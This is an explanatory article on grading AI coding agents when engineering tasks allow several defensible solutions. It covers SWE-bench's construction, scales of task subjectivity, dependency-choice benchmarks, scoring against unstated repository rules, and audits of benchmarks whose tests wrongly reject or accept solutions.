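# Grading AI agents on engineering tasks with several defensible solutions

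## Why an engineering task can have several right answers

An AI coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task step by step, reading files, running terminal commands, editing code and checking the result. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure. The usual procedure is to run tests, which are short programs that call the finished code and check what it returns. Tests make it easy to check whether code works, but they show much less about whether the agent made good choices, which are a large part of engineering. Two competent engineers will often fix the same bug in different ways, and each can give reasons for their approach.

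### One bug, four repairs

Some tests in a Python project might fail because the code cannot read dates in ISO 8601, the international standard format, such as "2011-11-04T00:05:23Z", where the final Z stands for UTC. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task to illustrate DepDec-Bench, a proposed benchmark of how agents choose third-party packages. Under a stated rule against new packages, a solution that calls an installed library would pass, while one that adds a package or uses a hand-written parser would fail. Without that rule, an engineer has at least four ways to make the tests pass.

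The project may already include dateutil, a third-party library for handling dates. If so, the repair needs only one call to the library's `isoparse` function and adds no new dependency, meaning outside code that the project relies on and has to keep up to date.

Python's standard library also has a parser, `datetime.fromisoformat`. According to the Python documentation, it has accepted most ISO 8601 formats since version 3.11. Before that, it accepted only the formats that Python itself writes. Python writes UTC as "+00:00", so the string above would still fail on version 3.10.

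An engineer could instead add a new package such as iso8601, which is small and only parses ISO 8601 dates. For fuller parsing, pyiso8601's *ISO 8601 Parsing for Python* recommends arrow, pendulum, dateutil or the standard library.

The last option is to write the parser by hand, which takes a few lines for a single format but far more for the whole standard. In dateutil's source code, for example, the parser has to check that separators are consistent, convert week-numbered dates (4 January always falls in week 1), allow hour 24 only at exactly midnight, and handle several ways of writing a time zone. The best argument for writing the parser by hand is that an engineer who needs only one format can skip nearly all of this.

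The repairs agree on the string above, given a recent Python, and part ways on others.

| Repair | Adds a dependency | Result for "2011-11" | Result for "2011-11-04T00:05:23" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `isoparse` from dateutil, already installed | No | 1 November 2011 | A time with no zone |
| `fromisoformat` from the standard library | No | An error | A time with no zone |
| The iso8601 package | Yes | 1 November 2011 | A time in UTC, by default |
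| A hand-written parser | No | Up to its author | Up to its author |

The last column can matter a good deal because Python raises an error when code checks which of two times is earlier and only one of them has a zone. Switching to iso8601 could therefore break a comparison in another file. If no test in the project covers such strings, all four repairs pass.

### Three kinds of choice

Choosing among the four is a decision about dependencies. Singla and colleagues break this kind of decision into smaller ones: whether to use an outside library, which package, which version, whether something already in the project would do, and how to record the choice in the manifest, the file that lists a project's packages. They write that such choices "rarely have a single correct answer". The hand-written parser is a realistic option too. When Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, looked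 closely at 11 patches by the models of the time, they found "primitive Python code" that ignored both outside libraries and the rest of the project. Agents have improved a lot since then, but Orlanski (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, reports that they still tend to reimplement code they could reuse.

An agent must also choose a structure and interface, including where the parser lives, what its function is called, which arguments it takes, and what happens on bad input. Orlanski's benchmark deliberately leaves this choice open. It gives an agent a list of capabilities that a library must have but prescribes no design. Three other agents then write programs with the library, and the grade depends on how correct and simple those programs are. On eleven of the fifteen design tasks, the agents' libraries used the same abstractions as the human-written production library.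 The number of designs a task permits is therefore a poor guide to how much the agents' answers will vary.

Solutions can also differ in scope, meaning how much of the project they change. An engineer can fix the one function that fails, or replace all the date handling in the codebase so that the same bug does not appear elsewhere. Jimenez and colleagues compared patch sizes on tasks where patches from Claude 2, the best model in their main comparison, applied cleanly. The model changed 19.6 lines on average, while human engineers changed 44.1. Many of the human patches also improved the surrounding structure and prevented later problems. Claude 2 solved under 5% of the tasks in that setting, so its results don't show that short patches are better, but a short patch that works is easier to review and less likely to break something. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter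 a repository, might reasonably want either the narrow fix or the broad one.

### How a SWE-bench task is made and scored

Much of the grading in this field follows SWE-bench, and the way SWE-bench was built explains which of these choices a benchmark can detect. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the human-written change. They discarded candidates that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, roughly one in forty of the original pull requests.

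According to SWE-bench's documentation, each task includes the base commit (the snapshot of the project from which the task starts), the text of the issue, the human patch, the patch to the tests, and two lists of tests. The agent receives the snapshot and the issue text, but does not see the tests or the human patch, which serves as the reference solution. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines.

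When the agent has finished, the grader applies its patch to the snapshot and runs the tests on both lists. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and there are about nine of them per task on average. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. In the account given in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a release that cut the benchmark down to 500 human-checked tasks, the fail-to-pass tests establish that the edit solves the issue and the pass-to-pass tests that it has broken nothing unrelated. The rule for each task is strict:

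resolved = the patch applies, and every fail-to-pass test passes, and every pass-to-pass test passes.

The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no partial credit. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists many successors, including versions for Java, issues with images, adding features, and longer tasks.

Suppose the maintainer fixed the date bug with `isoparse` and wrote tests that feed in full timestamps and compare the results. All four repairs can earn the same mark because the grader doesn't check which library a patch imports. Jimenez and colleagues count this as a strength because it gives models "creative freedom" to depart from the human patch.

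That freedom ends wherever the tests check something the issue left open. If the issue mentions only full timestamps, but the maintainer knows `isoparse` can read "2011-11" and adds a test for it, the standard-library repair will fail despite doing everything the issue asked for. Marking a valid solution wrong in this way is called a false rejection. Tests can just as easily produce a false acceptance, where a faulty solution is marked right. If every timestamp in the tests ends in Z, a hand-written parser that ignores time zones will pass, but it will later read a time marked "+04:00" four hours wrong.

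False rejections of this kind occur in real benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a code checker for Python, in which the issue asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that produces perfect diagrams through a function with another name fails on import, before any test checks a diagram. Tests can also cover more than the prompt describes. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, the human pull request fixed three issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one. These mismatches arise because engineers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to judge every possible solution, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal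 from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a successor benchmark.

In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that grading against a single reference is fair only if the task description is tight enough to force the agent into the choices that the reference's author made. (They work at Tessl, a vendor in this area, and have built their own agent system.) Taken literally, their claim is too strong, because tests that use only the timestamps described in the issue grade four quite different repairs fairly. The prompt has to specify everything the tests depend on: names, arguments, error messages and the range of inputs. But the objection holds for the work they have in mind, where developers ask an agent to define an interface or choose an architecture, because the tests then depend on a great many details.

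### Equal answers, better answers and disputed answers

Even with perfect tests, "several right answers" can mean different things, and the differences matter for grading.

Some answers are equally correct. For example, if a project has no naming convention that favours `parse_timestamp` or `read_timestamp` for a new helper, the choice between them matters little. A grader should accept both names and give them the same mark.

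Other acceptable answers differ in quality. Suppose a project already uses dateutil throughout, but an agent writes a hundred-line date parser that passes every test. The parser is defensible because it meets the stated requirements and a competent engineer could justify it, perhaps by pointing out that the project now controls the code. Most reviewers would still prefer a one-line call to dateutil. A pass/fail score doesn't reflect that preference, since both solutions pass.

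For other choices, experts disagree about which answer is best. Suppose a project runs on Python 3.12 with dateutil installed, and needs to parse only full timestamps. One engineer picks `fromisoformat`, because each outside package is one more thing to track. Another picks `isoparse`, because the neighbouring code calls it and the new code should behave the same way. They know the same facts but weigh them differently. A task's subjectivity is how much competent engineers with the same information disagree about the best solution.

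The phrase "given the same information" matters in that definition because engineers may disagree only because the task description left out a fact. If the dispute ends when someone mentions that the project must also run on Python 3.10, the engineers didn't differ in judgement. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) distinguishes facts, which anyone can check, from preferences, which are a stakeholder's inclinations, and from decisions, which are formal choices by someone with the authority to make them. The supported Python version is a fact. A taste for few dependencies is a preference, and it becomes a decision when the maintainer writes "no new dependencies" into the project's rules. After that, an agent that adds iso8601 has broken a rule, however good the package is.

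A single task usually mixes all of these. In the date bug, the helper's name does not matter, the hundred-line parser is worse than the call, and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether to use dateutil or the standard library. A benchmark's author needs to ask other engineers which answers are worse and which are only disputed, because a strong personal preference feels the same in both cases and the author cannot reliably tell them apart alone.

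### Why the question grows with autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person specifying or approving it. A prompt such as "call `isoparse`, keep the function's signature, change no other file" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, while "Dates are broken, please fix" leaves nearly everything. If the agent can choose among four ways to parse, two places to put the parser and two extents of change, there are sixteen possible patches, and each instruction the person omits leaves more of them open to the agent. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* also says that under-specification gives agents a large space for interpretation and can make their solutions diverge.

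Benchmark prompts are near the detailed end of this range, and are often more detailed than everyday prompts. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) note that a standard benchmark task describes the problem in full, including any interface details the tests need, whereas real users tend to start with a brief or vague request. In the real coding sessions they drew on, the most common pattern was for the agent to write more than 99% of the code. They rebuilt 75 benchmark tasks so that a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. The share of tasks solved fell from 50.7% to 26.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 48.0% to 24.7% for GPT 5.5.

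The study is better evidence of how little people specify at the outset than of how well agents fill the gaps, and that fall is not a measure of bad choices. The simulated user was meant to state every requirement eventually, and the tests stayed the same. Forgotten requirements and plain technical bugs each made up about a third of the failure labels, while misreadings and bad assumptions made up about 14%.

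Sometimes nobody fills in the missing details later, and the agent has explicit permission to choose them. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark built on incomplete client requirements, instructs the agent in its coding prompt to pick a reasonable implementation for whatever the materials leave unspecified. A grader that accepts only one particular implementation would then penalize the agent for following instructions.

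How quickly people are handing over such choices is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work had shortened somewhat since mid-January 2026, possibly because the user base had doubled and people had returned from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

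A person can stop approving an agent's steps and still specify the task in detail. Someone who auto-approves everything may have written a page of requirements first. But step-by-step approval gives a person who forgot to mention dependencies a chance to object when the agent proposes to install iso8601. Without it, the reviewer can first notice the new package in the finished pull request, and only by reading the manifest. Singla and colleagues plan tasks with varying degrees of subjectivity so that a benchmark can still evaluate agents, or at least characterise them, as they become more autonomous.

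## Deciding how much choice a task leaves and writing the prompt to match

Singla and colleagues want DepDec-Bench to include tasks "along a range of subjectivity". Their January 2026 paper defines no levels, and they do not appear to have published any since. Anyone building a similar benchmark therefore has to work out where each task falls on that range. It makes sense to do this before settling on a prompt, because one added sentence can remove most of the agent's choice.

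### Letting several engineers choose

The direct way to measure subjectivity is to give several competent engineers the same repository and the same prompt, keep their answers apart, and see what they choose. They can build the whole solution or, to save money, only name their choice and defend it in a few sentences. The cheaper version is probably less reliable, since people change their minds once they start coding. Either way, the share who make the most common choice gives a rough measure:

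agreement = engineers who made the most common choice ÷ engineers asked.

Suppose a web service reads its settings from a file, and the task is to reject invalid settings at start-up with a useful message. Library A can validate data and is already in the project's manifest. Library B would be a new package, but it produces clearer error messages. An engineer could also write custom code. Of five engineers, three choose library A, two choose library B, and none writes custom code, so agreement is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

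When five people choose between two options, 60% is the lowest level of agreement possible. Small groups also produce misleading majorities. If engineers at large were evenly divided between A and B, a group of five would still split four to one about 31% of the time and agree unanimously about 6% of the time. So a task with 80% agreement is not clearly less subjective than one with 60%. The absence of custom code is also weak evidence. If one engineer in five would write the checks by hand, a group of five would include nobody who does so about a third of the time. A designer who marks an option wrong because nobody in the group chose it will reject some defensible solutions.

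The share also doesn't show why the engineers chose as they did. After they have answered, the designer can show them the other options and ask whether they would accept each one in review and whether they think it is worse than their own. The same three-to-two split can have different explanations. All five engineers may be happy with either library. Or the two who chose B may say they missed A in the manifest, and everyone then ranks A higher. Or both groups may stand by their choice, one because it wants few packages and the other because it has spent hours on support work caused by unclear error messages.

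The designer should also ask each engineer which fact would change their mind. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a paper on labelling text for subjective language tasks, separates disagreement caused by unclear criteria from disagreement that remains because the evidence has several dimensions. The first kind needs tighter definitions and tie-breaking rules, and the second needs a scheme that allows several labels. The same distinction applies to engineering tasks. If one engineer assumed that the service must run on machines where nobody can install new packages, the designer should state in the prompt whether this is true and ask a new group. If the engineers disagree about whether few packages matter more than clear messages, more facts won't settle it, so the designer has to write a rule that does or accept both libraries.

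Low agreement alone doesn't show whether a task poses a genuine dilemma or just has vague instructions. In *GAIN* (2026), a non-software benchmark of decisions under imperfect norms, people chose whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the matter. Their agreement was 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *GAIN* treats this as evidence of genuine dilemmas and concludes that a majority vote shouldn't determine the correct answer. That caution seems right, but vague instructions could also produce an alpha of 0.11, so the reasons people give matter more than the number.

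### A four-step scale, and a prompt for each step

The engineers' choices and their reactions to each other's choices are enough to place a decision on a simple scale. The scale below is an illustration, not a published standard.

| Step | What the engineers' answers look like | What the prompt needs |
|---|---|---|
| One choice meets the rules | Nearly everyone chooses the same option and can point to the rule that excludes the others | The rule itself, unless the repository makes it clear |
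| Several choices are equal | Choices vary, and everyone accepts the others without a preference | Nothing about the choice, or a note that either will do |
| Several choices are acceptable but unequal | Everyone accepts several options and ranks them in much the same order | The goals that make one option better, such as easy upkeep |
| Experts disagree | Engineers rank the options differently, and more information doesn't settle it | Requirements that leave the choice open, and perhaps a request for reasons |

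A task's place on this scale depends on both the prompt and the repository. In the settings task, experts disagree about A and B when the prompt asks only for invalid settings to be rejected. Adding "do not add packages" rules out B and leaves a choice between A and hand-written checks, which most reviewers would call acceptable but not equally good. "Validate the settings with library A" leaves one choice. The programming work hardly changes between these versions, so the scale doesn't measure difficulty. Because rewording can change a task's place on the scale, the designer needs to ask engineers again after any substantial rewrite.

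A prompt can be short and still fair. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks from Toptal, a company that runs a network of freelance engineers. Each task writer drafts a request like one a senior engineer would assign, describing what is wanted but not how to do it, and reviewers send back drafts that prescribe an implementation. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has a great deal to decide. To check that the grading is fair, the designer can list everything the grader will look at and, for each item, point to the sentence in the prompt or the place in the repository where the agent could have learned of it.

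Whether the agent can ask questions is also part of the prompt. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites experiments with less detailed versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the measured success rate depended both on the information supplied and on whether the agent could get clarification. In the settings task, an engineer's best first step might be to ask "May I add a package?" before touching the code. A benchmark can't give credit for that question if it provides no way to ask or discards runs in which the agent stops to ask. The designer should therefore decide beforehand whether to allow questions and what answer the agent will get.

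### The 2024 scale for faulty tasks

A published four-level scale looks similar but measures something else. When OpenAI prepared SWE-bench Verified in 2024, 93 software developers with Python experience rated 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. For each task, they labelled two possible flaws from 0 to 3 in order of severity: an underspecified issue description and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), which later automated the procedure, describes the levels roughly as follows.

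| Label | Issue description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear requirements | Cover all reasonable solutions |
| 1 | Some details missing, but an experienced developer can infer a sensible solution | Cover most solutions, though perhaps not unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with several possible interpretations | Miss several reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to solve without clarification | Far too narrow or too broad for the issue |

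Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe of their three labels. It then removed every task rated 2 or 3 for either its description or its tests, and any with other major problems. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

Those percentages depend heavily on the rule for combining labels, because one developer out of three could remove a task. If the developers had judged independently, each would have needed to flag only about 27% of the test suites for 61% to get at least one flag (1 − 0.73³ ≈ 0.61). Their judgements surely overlapped somewhat, so the true individual rate was probably higher, but the 61.1% doesn't mean that most developers objected to most of the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was likely to remove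 too many tasks, and accepted this to be more confident in the ones it kept. Its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified still found faulty tasks among them.

One of its examples shows how this scale differs from a scale of subjectivity. In an issue filed for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they have missed something. An engineer could make the argument work, remove it, or keep it for now and warn users that it will be removed. The hidden test accepts only the warning, in the exact words that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. On the 2024 scale this is a bad task, and the remedy was to discard it. A designer who wanted to study choice could keep the task by putting the warning and its wording into the prompt, or by writing tests that accept any of the three fixes.

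The scale suited OpenAI's purpose, which was to assemble tasks that agents could fairly pass or fail. But ambiguity counts as a defect on it, and a benchmark of engineering choices leaves some things open on purpose. The settings task's description could score 0 because it makes clear which settings the service must reject, even though experts disagree about which library should do it.

The ratings also show how hard it is to judge such things consistently. Oliva and colleagues reduced the 2024 labels to acceptable (0 or 1) and unacceptable (2 or 3) and calculated the developers' agreement. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and either 0.24 or 0.21 for the descriptions, as their paper gives both figures. The usual minimum for reliable labels is about 0.67. They then tried the procedure on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar dataset, with seven annotators and two ratings per task. Despite a week of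 calibration, seven weeks of rating and about 882 hours of work, agreement never reached the minimum. Weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for descriptions and from just below zero to 0.39 for tests.

Oliva and colleagues conclude that what counts as a clear issue or an adequate test is inherently subjective, but some of their own results suggest that the disagreement came from unfamiliarity with the projects. Annotators agreed more about tests in the week when many tasks came from pydantic, a project they had already discussed in depth, and agreed least when they reached SQLGlot, where they lacked background knowledge. People who don't know a project will argue over matters that its maintainers settled years ago, which makes a task look more subjective than it is. The five engineers in the settings example should therefore know the repository or get enough time to study it, and the designer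 should record how well each of them knows it.

### DepDec-Bench's tracks, families and pairs

DepDec-Bench would vary how much choice each task leaves by presenting it in two versions. In the policy-specified track, the prompt includes the project's rules about dependencies, such as a ban on new packages. In the policy-unspecified track, the prompt omits the rules, but the graders still use them for scoring, with metrics for reuse, restraint and safe versions alongside the tests. A designer who uses engineers to measure how much choice each version leaves needs a separate group for each, because engineers who have read the rules would still have them in mind when considering the version without them.

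Singla and colleagues plan four families of tasks. In "reuse available", the project already has a package that does the job, so the agent should find and call it. "Justified addition" covers jobs where no installed package will do and adding a new one is reasonable. "Avoid unnecessary addition" covers jobs that need no new package, such as those the standard library already handles. In "policy-safe version", the agent must choose a release that satisfies the project's security and other rules.

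These task families probably leave different amounts of choice even when the prompt includes every rule. A dozen releases may satisfy a ban on known vulnerabilities. When adding a package is justified, engineers can agree that they need a date library and still disagree about whether to install iso8601 or arrow. A single subjectivity level for a whole family would hide these differences, so each task needs its own.

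Singla and colleagues also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a dependency is present, because a fixed habit can look like good judgement on a single task. In one copy of the settings task, library A is in the manifest, and in the other it is missing. The table below assumes that a new package is justified when A is missing.

| The agent's habit | Library A installed | Library A missing |
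|---|---|---|
| Always installs a new package | Fails, because it ignores A | Passes |
| Always writes the checks by hand | Fails, because it ignores A | Fails |
| Looks at the manifest and then decides | Passes | Passes |

Building a clean pair is harder than deleting a line from a manifest. If other files import library A, they will break without it, so the designer has to rewrite them too. The two copies then differ both in what is installed and in the example their code sets for the agent. The designer can avoid this rewriting by choosing a package that nothing near the task uses, but reuse is then less obviously right, because an engineer may hesitate to depend on a package that the rest of the project hardly uses.

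With an open prompt, the agent may never reach the decision the task is about. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built 60 tasks around popular packages in six ecosystems (package systems such as npm for JavaScript), with prompts that never mention a dependency. One asks for a new Python project for heavy numerical work, where the expected package is NumPy. Without any added controls, Claude Opus 5.5 left the expected package undeclared in 34 of 180 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 40. On the npm tasks, Opus declared it in only 9 of 30 runs. Sharma and colleagues excluded the runs without the package because they were studying which versions agents pick. DepDec-Bench would have to keep such runs, because doing without a package is one of the choices it is meant to score.

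### Is it fair to score against a withheld rule?

The main objection to the policy-unspecified track is that it punishes defensible choices. Suppose the graders of the settings task apply an unstated rule against new packages. Two of the five engineers chose library B after reading the same repository and prompt, so both would fail. An agent that fails for the same reason may have good judgement but have guessed the maintainer's preference wrongly.

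Graders make this mistake in practice. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a system for building benchmarks automatically, three engineers reviewed 58 grading verdicts and rated five wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details that were in the human patch but not in the task description, such as particular enum values (the fixed options a setting can take). The sample is small and each task had only one reviewer, but all five errors are of the kind the objection predicts.

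Dependency versions raise the same problem. Sharma and colleagues count a dependency as stale if its declaration doesn't lead to the latest release. By that standard, Opus declared a stale version in 29% of the valid runs and DeepSeek in 39%. Much of this was carelessness. In GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a repository, both agents wrote old version tags from memory every time. But both also sometimes chose an older release deliberately because of a compatibility constraint, which the measure also counts as stale. In one run, DeepSeek saw the newest release of a MySQL connector, the first under a new numbering scheme, and picked an older one "for predictability". Some maintainers would approve of that choice and others wouldn't. In a task that starts a new project, the agent has no existing code from which to infer what its maintainer would prefer.

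Most repositories do contain such evidence. Vrdoljak and colleagues sensibly let task writers make a task hard by relying on unwritten conventions that an agent can discover in the repository. Task writers may not rely on facts that appear nowhere in the repository, or accept only one implementation without indicating this in the prompt.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two requirements that are fair to grade because the agent could have found them in the repository. The contribution guide of Jinja, a templating library, requires a changelog entry with every code change. An agent using Qwen 3.5 Flash added a feature, wrote tests and passed all 171 functional checks, but didn't update the changelog. The prompt hadn't mentioned a changelog, but the agent could have read the guide. In Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens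 for language models, the existing code repairs a certain kind of malformed text before retrying the encoding, and a comment explains why. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash added another route to the same encoder without the repair. No document states this rule, but an engineer who read the neighbouring function would have seen what to do.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a Django example that is harder to judge. Developers of this web framework fixed a problem with duplicate database results by calling `distinct()`, then reverted the fix because it mishandled duplicates on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead. An agent built on Gemini 3 Pro used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests. Marking it down seems fair if it could read the old tickets. If it had only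 a snapshot of the code, it would have had to suspect the PostgreSQL problem on its own. Yu and colleagues record each constraint as a design problem with one or more options and the conditions that suit each one. This is better than a flat rule because a grader can accept an unusual option where its conditions hold.

### Checking that an agent could have inferred the rule

A designer can start by looking for evidence both for and against the rule. A system built by He et al. does this by writing out each candidate rule with its scope, trigger condition and any exceptions, then listing the code the rule would govern and inspecting some or all of it. In Jinja, the system started with the rule that every filter that turns a sequence into a single value returns a special "undefined" value when the sequence is empty. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` do this, but `sum` normally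 returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, so the system narrowed the rule to filters that pick out one element. It also recorded that `min` and `max` share a helper function and so don't count as independent support.

For a rule against new packages, the equivalent check is to read the contribution guide and the manifest's history. If the maintainers accepted three new packages for similar jobs last year, the repository contradicts the rule. A short list of dependencies is weak support for the rule, because the project may never have needed more. Software can help with the search, but a person should check the results before anyone grades with them. In a sample of the rules that He and colleagues' system accepted, only 86% were correct.

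The evidence has to come from the repository itself, since general experience can mislead. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor documents of 12 projects into 823 checkable rules and found that only 12 of the rules had a close counterpart in another project. Django requires an issue number in its commit messages, but Flask, another web framework, prohibits one.

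Evidence that looks obvious to someone who already knows the rule may not be obvious to others, so the designer should also test it on two groups of engineers, giving one the prompt with the rule and the other the prompt without it. If everyone in the informed group follows the rule but only three in five of the others do, the rule is clear and possible to follow, but the repository doesn't convey it. The uninformed engineers can also write down what they think the project's rules are, which helps to separate those who inferred the rule from those who happened to comply. There is no agreed pass mark for the uninformed group. Near unanimity seems right if an agent that breaks the rule fails the whole task, and a lower figure might do if it loses only a few points.

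Agents are a poor substitute for people here, because an agent can fail to find a rule even when told where to look. Dang and colleagues gave agents the web address of the project's contribution documents and told them to check there before starting. On average, the agents tried to open a document in 28.9% of runs and retrieved text from one in 12.6%. When they put the rules in a local file, average compliance rose by about nine percentage points, to 64.4% with one agent framework and 67.0% with another. Low compliance in the policy-unspecified track therefore doesn't show that the rule was impossible to infer.

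Example patches can show that a rule is worth scoring. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes with a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an additional engineering constraint, and another that fixes the bug and respects it. The pair shows that the constraint requires something beyond the fix and that a solution can satisfy both, but not that an agent could have known about the constraint. Similarly, He and colleagues tested their checks on 114 compliant patches and 341 that each broke a particular rule. The checks accepted all the compliant patches and caught 302 of the violations. All 39 misses involved misleading documentation, because the check detects whether the documentation changed, not whether it is true. For a withheld rule, the designer should add patches that make the other defensible choices. Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for 35 of their 100 tasks, and the grader had to accept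 these alternative valid solutions. In the settings task, one such patch uses library B, and if the rule rejects it, the designer has to explain why.

Prompts can also reveal a rule by accident. In a sample of 84 pairings of a task with a rule that applied to it, He and colleagues found that the prompt stated the rule fully in 11, partly in 20 and not at all in 53. A request to "keep the change light", for example, hints at a rule about dependencies, so a prompt containing it fits neither track of a benchmark that has only two. The designer can delete such hints from the policy-unspecified version or record them and report those tasks separately.

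If a rule cannot be inferred, the designer can state it in the prompt, stop scoring it, or add evidence of it to the repository. For a policy-unspecified task, the best repair is probably a line in the contribution guide, since the prompt still omits the rule and the agent still has to find it. This does make the task easier, because the agent can read the rule instead of working out the maintainers' preference from their code.

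## Testing behaviour without prescribing the implementation

After settling the prompt, a designer needs tests that accept every solution the prompt allows. Tests taken from a maintainer's pull request often reject some of these solutions. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used benchmarks built from such tests and found faults in a large share of the tasks it examined.

### What OpenAI's audits found

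For its February audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI chose 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, as with pylint's `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description left out, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

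The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since models keep failing tasks with unfair tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 if the rest have no such flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the share of invalid tasks at roughly 5% to 10%, and noted that a looser criterion could bring it closer to 5%. The estimates probably differ in part because reviewers disagree about how much an engineer should be able to infer.

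OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In July it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the repository for each flagged task, running tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final judgement. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks got neither review, so both counts may be too low.

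The faults fell into four main types, which push scores in different directions.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests check and an engineer couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |
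| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to behaviour that the tests contradict | False rejection |

One misleading prompt concerns a function that writes a table of contents. The prompt specifies the format down to individual spaces, and its example has one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, the sound ones can account for at most about 70 of those 80 points, so at least about 10 came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. The engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review chose it in 4.1%, which suggests that this fault is easy to miss.

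OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it benefits when a failure turns out to be the benchmark's fault. But its published examples are easy to check, and the one about spaces is hard to dispute. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

### How wrong verdicts can reverse a ranking

False rejections lower a score and false acceptances raise it. For any one agent:

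observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Here p is the share of tasks the agent really solves, r is the share of its correct solutions that the tests reject, and f is the share of its faulty solutions that they accept. The first term counts the correct solutions that pass, and the second counts the faulty ones that pass. The table applies the formula to two imaginary agents. B is the better engineer of the two.

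| The tests' errors | Agent A (p = 0.60) | Agent B (p = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The same for both: r = 0.24, f = 0.085 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Different: f = 0 for both, r = 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the last row, A scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and B scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so the worse agent scores eight points higher. B scores lower than A whenever the tests reject more than about 19% of B's correct work.

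Errors that affect both agents equally do less harm. They multiply the gap between the agents by 1 − r − f, which shrinks a ten-point gap to just under seven in the middle row, but they can't reverse the agents' order unless r and f add up to more than 1. The rates in that row come from an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, a company that builds training data for AI models, as reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. They are rough because the audit measured how often the tests disagreed with a judge, which isn't the same as how often the tests were wrong, as noted in *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer.

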